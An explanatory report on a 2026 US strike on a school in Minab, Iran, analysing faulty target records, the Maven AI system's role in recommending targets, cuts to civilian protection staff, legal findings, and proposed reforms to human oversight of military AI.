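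The collateral damage estimate, which helps determine who approves a strike, starts from the file's description of the target. Staff who believe a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard have no reason to count schoolchildren inside it. The Pentagon has not published its estimate for the school. Staff may have expected some harm to people nearby, but they can't have counted the pupils unless someone knew the building was a school.

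A simple formula illustrates the problem. Let N be the number of civilians who would die if a supposed military building were really a school, and let q be the probability that it is one. The expected civilian deaths inside the building are

q × N

Staff who treat the file as certain set q at zero, so expected civilian deaths come out at zero whether the building would hold ten children or 500. The threshold of 30 deaths in Iraq in 2003 would not have caught such an error. Neither would Israel's limit of 20 in October 2023, or the strictest possible rule, under which any strike expected to kill even one civilian goes to a senior commander.

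Suppose instead that staff assumed a 1% chance that the file was wrong and that a mistake would kill 150 people. The expected number of deaths would be 1.5, and under a strict rule the strike would need approval at a higher level. The 1% is illustrative, since nobody has published the target database's error rate. At that rate, a list of 1,000 buildings would contain about ten serious mistakes, and commanders could not identify them from the casualty estimates alone.

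Escalation would still do little good if the senior commander read only the same file. Someone had to check what the building was before the estimate could put the strike in the right tier.

By recording the school as part of the base, the military left its pupils out of the estimates of civilian harm for nearby targets as well as for the school itself. Amnesty International found that guided weapons hit 12 other structures in the adjacent Guard compound. If staff had recorded the school correctly, they would have counted the pupils as civilians at risk from those attacks, and planners might have used smaller weapons near the school or waited until it was closed.

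### Maven's part in the strike

The campaign against Iran relied heavily on AI. Senior US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, suggested around 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a more modest role for Claude, quickly scanning and summarising documents. Neither account shows that Claude was involved in selecting the school.

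In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people for the error. They said intelligence staff had failed to recognise changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti adds that AI would be unlikely to make such a mistake because it can take in far more information than a system run by people.

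That last argument depends on what the software does with the information. A program used to compare old and new images might well spot a football pitch, but one that ranks buildings from an official database can repeat the database's mistake much faster than a person could. Maven was available before the strike and evidently did not prevent it, so AI's ability to find the error in principle is weak evidence about the system the military used.

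Bloomberg gave a fuller account in September, when it reported on the unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Officials involved in the inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. According to Bloomberg's sources, as described by EconoTimes, military records still classed the school as a Guard facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They said some people at Central Command trusted the recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

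Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's findings in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. Palantir, the company behind Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". It said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, though it later added a feature for reviewing the intelligence again.

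The headline of Erfan's article goes further than the findings the article describes. The officials listed AI as one of several causes, and the problem they described was people's reliance on the software. This fits most of what Albergotti's sources said in March. People created the faulty record, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and some staff took the absence of a warning to mean the record was sound. Psychologists would call that last step an error of omission.

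CNN's report is harder to reconcile with this. Its sources said the target-development platform did contain warnings and that officials bypassed them. It isn't clear whether this platform was Maven or a separate program. If it was separate, it could have displayed a warning that the file was old while Maven displayed none. The two reports may also describe different people, since the officers who dismissed a warning may not have told the staff who later relied on Maven.

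The kind of warning matters too, because an alert that a supposed barracks has a playground would be harder to ignore than an alert that the intelligence is several years old, which reveals little about any particular building. If hundreds of Iranian targets carried the same warning about age, staff might have dismissed it from habit, much as programmers approve nearly every permission prompt from a coding agent. This is a guess, since nobody has reported how many targets carried a warning. The Pentagon could settle the question by publishing the number of alerts and the number that staff investigated.

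David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a process in which people decided, and it did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Even if a person approved the strike, they could have done so in good faith after seeing a military label, a recommendation from Maven and a low estimate of civilian deaths.

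The school could probably have become a target without AI. The faulty record was years old, and US forces attacked large target lists in earlier wars with much slower software. AI may have made the strike more likely by helping a command prepare so many targets at once that it had less time to question each one. On the available evidence, Maven more likely passed on the error than created it. In Gaza, by contrast, Israeli officers described a system that generated new names and made its own mistakes about who was a militant.

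### Cuts to the civilian protection staff

The Pentagon's civilian protection programme was meant to provide some of the missing scrutiny. After Hegseth ordered cuts, its staff fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department, and Central Command's team went from ten to one. These figures come from Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. They are consistent with ProPublica's earlier count of around 200 staff before the 2025 cuts.

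No civilian harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the attack. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg linked this to the staff cuts and to decisions that affected the team's role. Critics of the cuts can therefore make a fairly strong case that a full team would have saved the children.

The best argument for their view is that a targeting officer starts with a list of supposed military buildings, whereas the civilian protection teams were meant to start by mapping where civilians lived. Someone mapping Minab's schools could have found this one without the target database.

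The number of reviewers also matters. If each check took half an hour, one person would have needed 500 hours, or around three months of full-time work, to examine all 1,000 of the first day's targets. Ten people would have needed about 50 hours each, a little over a working week. Even a team of ten had other duties, and US forces struck more than 3,000 targets in the first days. But the team could have started with buildings in towns or with files that nobody had updated for years.

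The programme's history is a reason for doubt. It began work in 2023, when the school had been visible in commercial images for about five years, and the record was still wrong when the cuts came in 2025. The staff may not have reached the records on Iran, since US forces were fighting elsewhere, but having the staff was clearly not enough to correct the database. They also had no power to stop a strike. If commanders did bypass repeated warnings to save time, they might have bypassed an adviser's warning too.

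An adviser's warning would probably have been more specific, though. A commander told "this building is a school" would have had much less discretion than one reminded that a file was old, and would have been legally required to remove the building from the list. It is uncertain whether anyone would have looked at Minab in time. The cuts probably removed one of the best remaining chances to catch the mistake, but the evidence doesn't show that the old team would have caught it.

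The Pentagon could test this claim by planting errors like the one at Minab in old target files and counting how many of those errors former members of the team find. This test would not show whether commanders would have listened to the team.

### Negligence, recklessness and the law

Amnesty International concluded that US forces failed to take feasible precautions, which it called a serious breach of the law of war. There is a strong case that a check was feasible, because the target was a fixed building, the strike was planned in advance and commercial satellite images showed what had changed.

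In September the UN mission went further and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from a target on the base next door. Some reports describe this as intentional targeting of a school, which readers could take to mean that the attackers knew it was a school. However, the mission's criticism of their verification assumes that they had failed to recognise it as one.

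The legal case therefore depends on how much they knew about the risk of a mistake. A negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed, while a reckless one is aware of it and goes ahead anyway. According to passages quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission called the failure "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States had acted recklessly. Under the mission's approach, not knowing that a building is protected does not fully excuse an attack. Central Command used that defence after Kunduz.

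The 2019 note never reached the commanders, so by itself it suggests a negligent organisation more than reckless officers. The warnings reported by CNN would be much stronger evidence of recklessness, because an officer who reads that a file needs checking and approves the target anyway knows there is a risk. Their weight would also depend on how specific they were and whether they reached the person who approved the strike, whom the Pentagon has not publicly identified.

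The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, so it had to assess the verification from outside. It noted that credible civil society groups considered outdated intelligence and other verification failures the most likely explanation. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026), law professor Gabor Rona argues that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

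The US government rejected the report. A White House spokesperson said that only the Iranian government had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because of what it called the anti-American and antisemitic rhetoric of the Human Rights Council, which had appointed the mission. In the statements that AP quoted, neither the White House nor the State Department explained how anyone had verified the target.

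The mission also accused the United States of a war crime in Lamerd, another southern town, where a strike on the same day hit a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. Central Command denies responsibility. Rona reports that the mission considered the attack disproportionate because the attacker chose a weapon that scatters fragments over a wide area. If US forces carried it out, the ordinary approval tiers should have been more useful there than at Minab, because a collateral damage estimate is designed to predict how far a weapon's effects will reach and which civilians are within that distance, if staff know the civilians are there.

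## Proposals to redesign the approval chain, 2024 to 2026

The US military still listed the Minab school as a military building because an analyst's correction never reached the official database. Central Command has since changed how its staff check old intelligence. Academics, campaigners and members of Congress want larger changes, but they disagree about where in the chain a check is most useful. Some would focus on the evidence in the file, others on the limits that commanders set before a campaign or on the conditions in which approvers work.

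### Checking the file before anyone signs

Approvers can't correct errors in a file that looks sound, so the most direct response to Minab is to keep flawed files from reaching them. A command could make target vetting compulsory, set a maximum age for satellite images and connect its databases.

Central Command has adopted part of this design. It has strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a commander authorises a strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. It also gives analysts more information from public sources about civilian activity near a target. It is unclear whether Central Command set a maximum age for images or made vetting compulsory.

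A simple model shows what an age limit could achieve. Suppose that each year a fraction r of the buildings on a target list change from military to civilian use. The chance that a file t years old is wrong is then

1 − (1 − r)^t

If r is 0.2% a year, an invented figure, a file based on seven-year-old images, like those reported for Minab, has a 1.4% chance of being wrong. A list of 1,000 such files would contain about 14 mistakes, and limiting the images' age to one year would cut that to about two. The real rate surely varies, since a building in a growing town changes use more often than a bunker in the desert. People move much faster than buildings change, and the money changer whom Israel tried to kill in Gaza had left within seven hours of the last check. A sensible rule might therefore accept information that is months old for a bunker but only minutes old for a person.

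New images help only if the person looking at them is willing to question the existing label. A 2018 image of the Minab school already showed a football pitch. A command could require the analyst to write down the evidence that a building is still military, which is harder to do from habit than confirming an existing label.

Connecting databases is also risky, because a system that merges records can overwrite a correct entry with a wrong one. It would be safer to suspend a target whenever two records conflict, until a named person resolves the conflict. Under that rule, the 2019 note about the school could have stopped the strike even if nobody remembered it.

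All this takes staff and time, which is why the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in 2018 against vetting every target. The Pentagon claimed that its 2022 civilian harm plan suited a large war as well as counterterrorism. David Deptula, the retired general who complained about slow approvals in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a targeting system built for counterinsurgency was unlikely to be useful against an opponent like China because of the pace and scale of such a war.

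His objection is strong for missile launchers that appear in the middle of a battle, but much weaker for fixed buildings on a list compiled over decades, which staff can recheck in peacetime. The Pentagon must also still by law maintain its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and the administration cannot close the centre unless Congress repeals that requirement. The main obstacle to this work is probably that too few people are assigned to it.

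### Software that looks for reasons to stop

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. CNA, a US research organisation that advises the military, had earlier proposed using AI to give alerts about civilians. An article in Just Security argues that targeting software should recognise protected emblems, such as the red cross. This would help protect hospitals and ambulances that display the emblems, but not unmarked places and vehicles such as schools and family cars.

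Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. The same speed should help it find reasons not to attack.

The alerts are more useful when fewer of them are false. If a list of 1,000 targets contains ten wrong ones, and the software flags eight of those along with 10% of the sound targets, staff receive 107 alerts. At half an hour each, they could investigate them all in about 54 working hours, compared with 500 for the whole list. But if the software flagged half of the sound targets, staff would receive about 500 alerts and would probably start dismissing them. Officials reportedly bypassed repeated warnings about old intelligence before Minab, so a better design might block a flagged target until someone records a reason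 for releasing it.

Like a second officer's check, this kind of check also needs to use different data from the recommendation it tests. The extra open-source material should help, because a school's listing in a business directory doesn't depend on what a US analyst entered years ago. But the new checks run on the same platform that produces the recommendations, and Maven can't correct the authoritative intelligence databases. A mistake that one analyst catches in Maven could therefore remain in the official record for the next user. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence will lead to deadly errors.

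The Pentagon could measure how independent the checks are by having the software identify the buildings in a sample of files twice, once with the official label hidden and once with it visible, and comparing the results. Testers could also deliberately mislabel some buildings. If the software usually repeats the wrong labels, it isn't providing much of a check.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would escalate uncertain or anomalous software outputs to people for further review. This could catch some errors that casualty thresholds miss, but a wrong database entry doesn't look uncertain. To flag the error at Minab, the software would have needed a second source that contradicted the entry.

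### Deciding the limits before an operation

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, thinks that checks on individual strikes come too late. Writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he argues that last-minute human overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest, because the approver is under stress and has very little time and no more information than the software.

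Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. The van may be harmless or full of explosives, and they have to judge by its movements, the timing and how close it is to known threats. He argues that developers can build these clues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a person, and that if they are not, a tired soldier's intuition is a poor basis for killing anyone.

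Any such model has to trade missed threats against innocent deaths. Imagine 1,000 white vans, ten of which carry bombs:

| Setting | Bombs found | Bombs missed | Harmless vans wrongly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: finds 90% of bombs, misjudges 5% of harmless vans | 9 | 1 | about 50 |
| Strict: finds 60% of bombs, misjudges 0.5% of harmless vans | 6 | 4 | about 5 |

The strict setting spares about 45 harmless vans but lets three more bombs through. Santoro wants senior people to choose the setting before an operation, through doctrine and the rules of engagement, because soldiers in the field can't make that choice consistently. Operators would still watch the system for signs of general failure, such as a drift in the pattern of attacks, but they wouldn't second-guess each decision.

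Critics reply that combat is too varied for any model. Santoro answers that a situation too unusual for a model trained on extensive data would probably also be too unusual for a hurried person. This is a good answer if the person has only the information the software has. But people can sometimes use other information, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. In Minab, an internet search could have identified the school.

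The harder problem is that nobody would judge the individual case. Commanders must judge proportionality for each attack, and a setting chosen months earlier can't do that by itself. Israel's limit of 20 civilian deaths was also set in advance, and officers who applied it to every junior militant were being consistent. Operators watching for drift would have seen attacks within the permitted range. They also wouldn't have noticed one school among the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran.

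Santoro would also extend responsibility for a wrongful death to the engineers who build a system, the officials who buy it and the leaders who authorise it. He would grade that responsibility as military law already does, from honest mistake to intentional wrongdoing. This is fair in principle, but sharing responsibility among more people makes it easier for each to blame another.

His argument is strongest for weapons that leave almost no time to check, like the Patriot batteries in 2003. It applies less to a planned strike on a building, because there is usually time for someone to look.

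### Learning from failures during a war

*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), published by the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, proposes a framework for catching faults that appear only in use, before they recur. Its two tiers are stages of work, not levels of expected harm from a strike. The first, Iterative Review, repeats the legal and technical review of a system as evidence comes in from the field. In the second, Iterative Assessment in Deployment, the people who plan attacks keep up with newly discovered faults and change how they use the system.

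Kwik illustrates the problem with two invented cases, neither of which involves recklessness. In the first, autonomous drones kill several civilians over a month because the patterns on traditional local clothing confuse the software when seen from a certain angle. Testers had checked the clothing but not from that angle, and several platoons have the same accident. In the second, officers under pressure word their requests to a targeting chatbot urgently. This makes the chatbot favor speed over accuracy, and the officers end up approving civilian targets. Kwik accepts that the first accident may have been unavoidable, but argues that a military should do everything feasible to prevent the second.

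The framework borrows from Bayesian reasoning, a way of revising an estimate as evidence arrives. Suppose testers found one error in 100 cases, and investigators then find four in the first 20 real strikes. Pooling the two gives five errors in 120 cases, or about 4%. But if real operations differ a lot from the tests, the 20 strikes should count for more, and the true rate may be closer to 20%. In either case, officials who approved the system because it was wrong 1% of the time should review that decision.

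Kwik presents this as best practice rather than a binding legal duty, and assumes users act in good faith. Many of the steps already exist in military doctrine, and the difficulty is getting forces to follow them consistently. The army investigator's advice on bomb factories after the Hawija strike was one such step.

The framework can't help the first victims, and it may be too slow to help many of the later ones. The monitoring group Airwars found that US and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Commanders who waited for the Pentagon to publish its findings on Minab would have learned nothing in time for the rest of the campaign. A faster version would send every unit a provisional warning within a day or two, before anyone had determined who was at fault. It would also need people to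 look for mistakes, which the Israeli military rarely did when it reviewed strikes in Gaza.

### Protecting the approver's time

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that examines human rights but can't pass legislation, held the hearing. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the commission listed five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon, which would have to run any slower approval process.

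One remedy is a minimum review time for each target, and another is a cap on how many targets a staff may approve in a day. For a staff of fixed size, the two amount to the same rule, because more minutes per target mean fewer targets a day.

Minimum review times are more practical than the pace of the campaign in Iran suggests. The campaign averaged 425 targets a day, so 27 people working eight-hour shifts could have spent 30 minutes on each one. If an analyst and a lawyer each needed 30 minutes, the work would have taken 54 people, still a small number for two large militaries. The first day's targets would have needed more people, but many of their files existed long before the war, so staff could have spread the work over weeks.

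According to Just Security, the bills before Congress don't settle how much time, information and independence approvers need. It urges lawmakers to consider how faster campaigns can include meaningful safeguards, but notes that the US military tends to resist limits on pace or scale. Commanders have a reasonable argument, since delay can also get people killed. Any rule would need an exception for troops under fire, and the strike cell Talon Anvil showed how far a unit can stretch such an exception. A minimum review time also wouldn't ensure a real review, because an officer could wait half an hour and then sign without opening the file.

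Planted errors would reveal whether officers do this. Airports already test their screeners this way, and Anthropic tested users of its coding agent. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill comes close to requiring such a test for weapons. It would ban autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgement, and the defense secretary could waive the ban only after the Pentagon showed that the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. That would require measuring how often the operators are wrong, using cases with known answers. A false target planted during a real campaign might get through and lead to an attack, so armed forces should run these tests only in exercises.

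A less demanding proposal is to keep better records. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the Pentagon said it was impossible to determine whether AI had played a part in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024 that led to civilian deaths. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. These would be most useful if they included refusals and the time spent on each file, because a reviewer who never refuses anything may not be examining the files properly. They should also treat approvals and refusals alike, unlike Pete Hegseth's November memo on counter-drone weapons.

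Congress could request some of these figures without passing a law. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) suggest what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and protections against civilian harm.

### What Congress might make binding

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put parts of several into its draft of the annual defence bill, and the House passed its own version on 22 July.

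| Proposal | What it would change | Progress by the summer of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two risk tiers for autonomous weapons and targeting AI | The Pentagon would assign each system a required level of human judgement | In the Senate draft |
| Repository of incidents | Staff would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | In the Senate draft; the House has a related reporting programme |
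| Wider Directive 3000.09 | The rules on autonomous weapons would also cover software that recommends targets | In the House version |
| Study of skills | The Pentagon would assess whether AI erodes the abilities of its personnel | In the Senate draft |
| Named commander | One person would be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | Separate bill by Senator Adam Schiff |
| Escalation of uncertain outputs | People would give doubtful results a further review | Separate bill by Gillibrand |

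The Senate's two tiers apply to systems, whereas the tiers for strikes apply to individual attacks. A system in the stricter tier would stay there whether its data was fresh or seven years old, so classifying systems can't replace checking each target.

The Senate draft also covers human control in more detail than the Pentagon's directive. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability to supervise the system, intervene or stop it, comply with the law and understand the context in which the weapon operates. Liang adds that systems would have to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Giovanni Rocco of the advocacy group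 Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the draft, including its incident repository.

The House provision is less detailed but would close a larger gap. It would extend the directive to AI used for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general, told the magazine that such software "begs for legislative oversight", but worried that restrictions would outlast the weaknesses that justified them. Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) also mentions AI that recommends targets, but only as part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, so it might not cover software used at headquarters.

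None of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before the military starts using an AI system, according to Just Security. They also barely address the early work on a target, where the Minab error occurred, so even a strict rule about the final decision would not have changed that target's file.

On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the final bill. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers had released versions that day. Negotiators were free to alter or drop the provisions each chamber had written in the summer. The bill still needed final votes and the president's signature.

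The law of war already binds US forces, and Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon, though the Pentagon can rewrite it. The defence act for fiscal 2026 is also law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's summary, its AI provisions include a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. Central Command's changes after Minab are internal procedures, which a later commander could presumably reverse.

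### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's terms

A company that supplies the software can also try to limit its use. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove two contract safeguards that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work, and signed a contract with OpenAI. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic unprecedented.

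The Pentagon has a serious argument that, in a democracy, elected officials should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a commander can't easily plan around a supplier's private rules. The weakness of "any lawful use" is that few laws deal specifically with military AI, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. A supplier that accepts the phrase therefore also accepts future policies it hasn't seen.

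The Senate draft would settle part of the dispute by law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would essentially ban using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement, and using it to track or profile people in the United States. The draft drops the waiver in Slotkin's bill. Legislation is a better place for such limits than a contract because it applies to every supplier and voters can hold lawmakers to account for it.

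Anthropic's limits and the proposed ban would have done little to prevent the Minab strike. Both deal mainly with weapons that act without a person, whereas the Pentagon insists that people approve every strike that Maven recommends. Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it. That distinction is much less clear in practice when an officer spends 20 seconds on each name.

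AI also remained part of targeting after the change of suppliers. In a sworn declaration in June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to work in Maven during the war with Iran. That work helped deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

### A moratorium on AI in targeting

Human rights groups want to go much further. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), submitted to United Nations exchanges on military AI in June, called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states agree on rules and guarantees. It also asked governments to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations, makes the same demands.

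A moratorium would remove the software's errors and probably slow the production of targets, which would give approvers more time. It wouldn't correct an old database, and it could take useful tools away from analysts trying to find civilians. Its scope would depend on what counts as the "basis" for a decision. Software that can only remove targets from a list might remain legal, since it never proposes an attack.

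Governments that expect to fight an opponent with AI are unlikely to give up AI alone, and the demand is not binding unless states adopt it. The separate Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so a few unwilling governments can block a treaty there. Transparency may be easier to obtain because a government can publish how it uses AI without waiting for its rivals to do the same.
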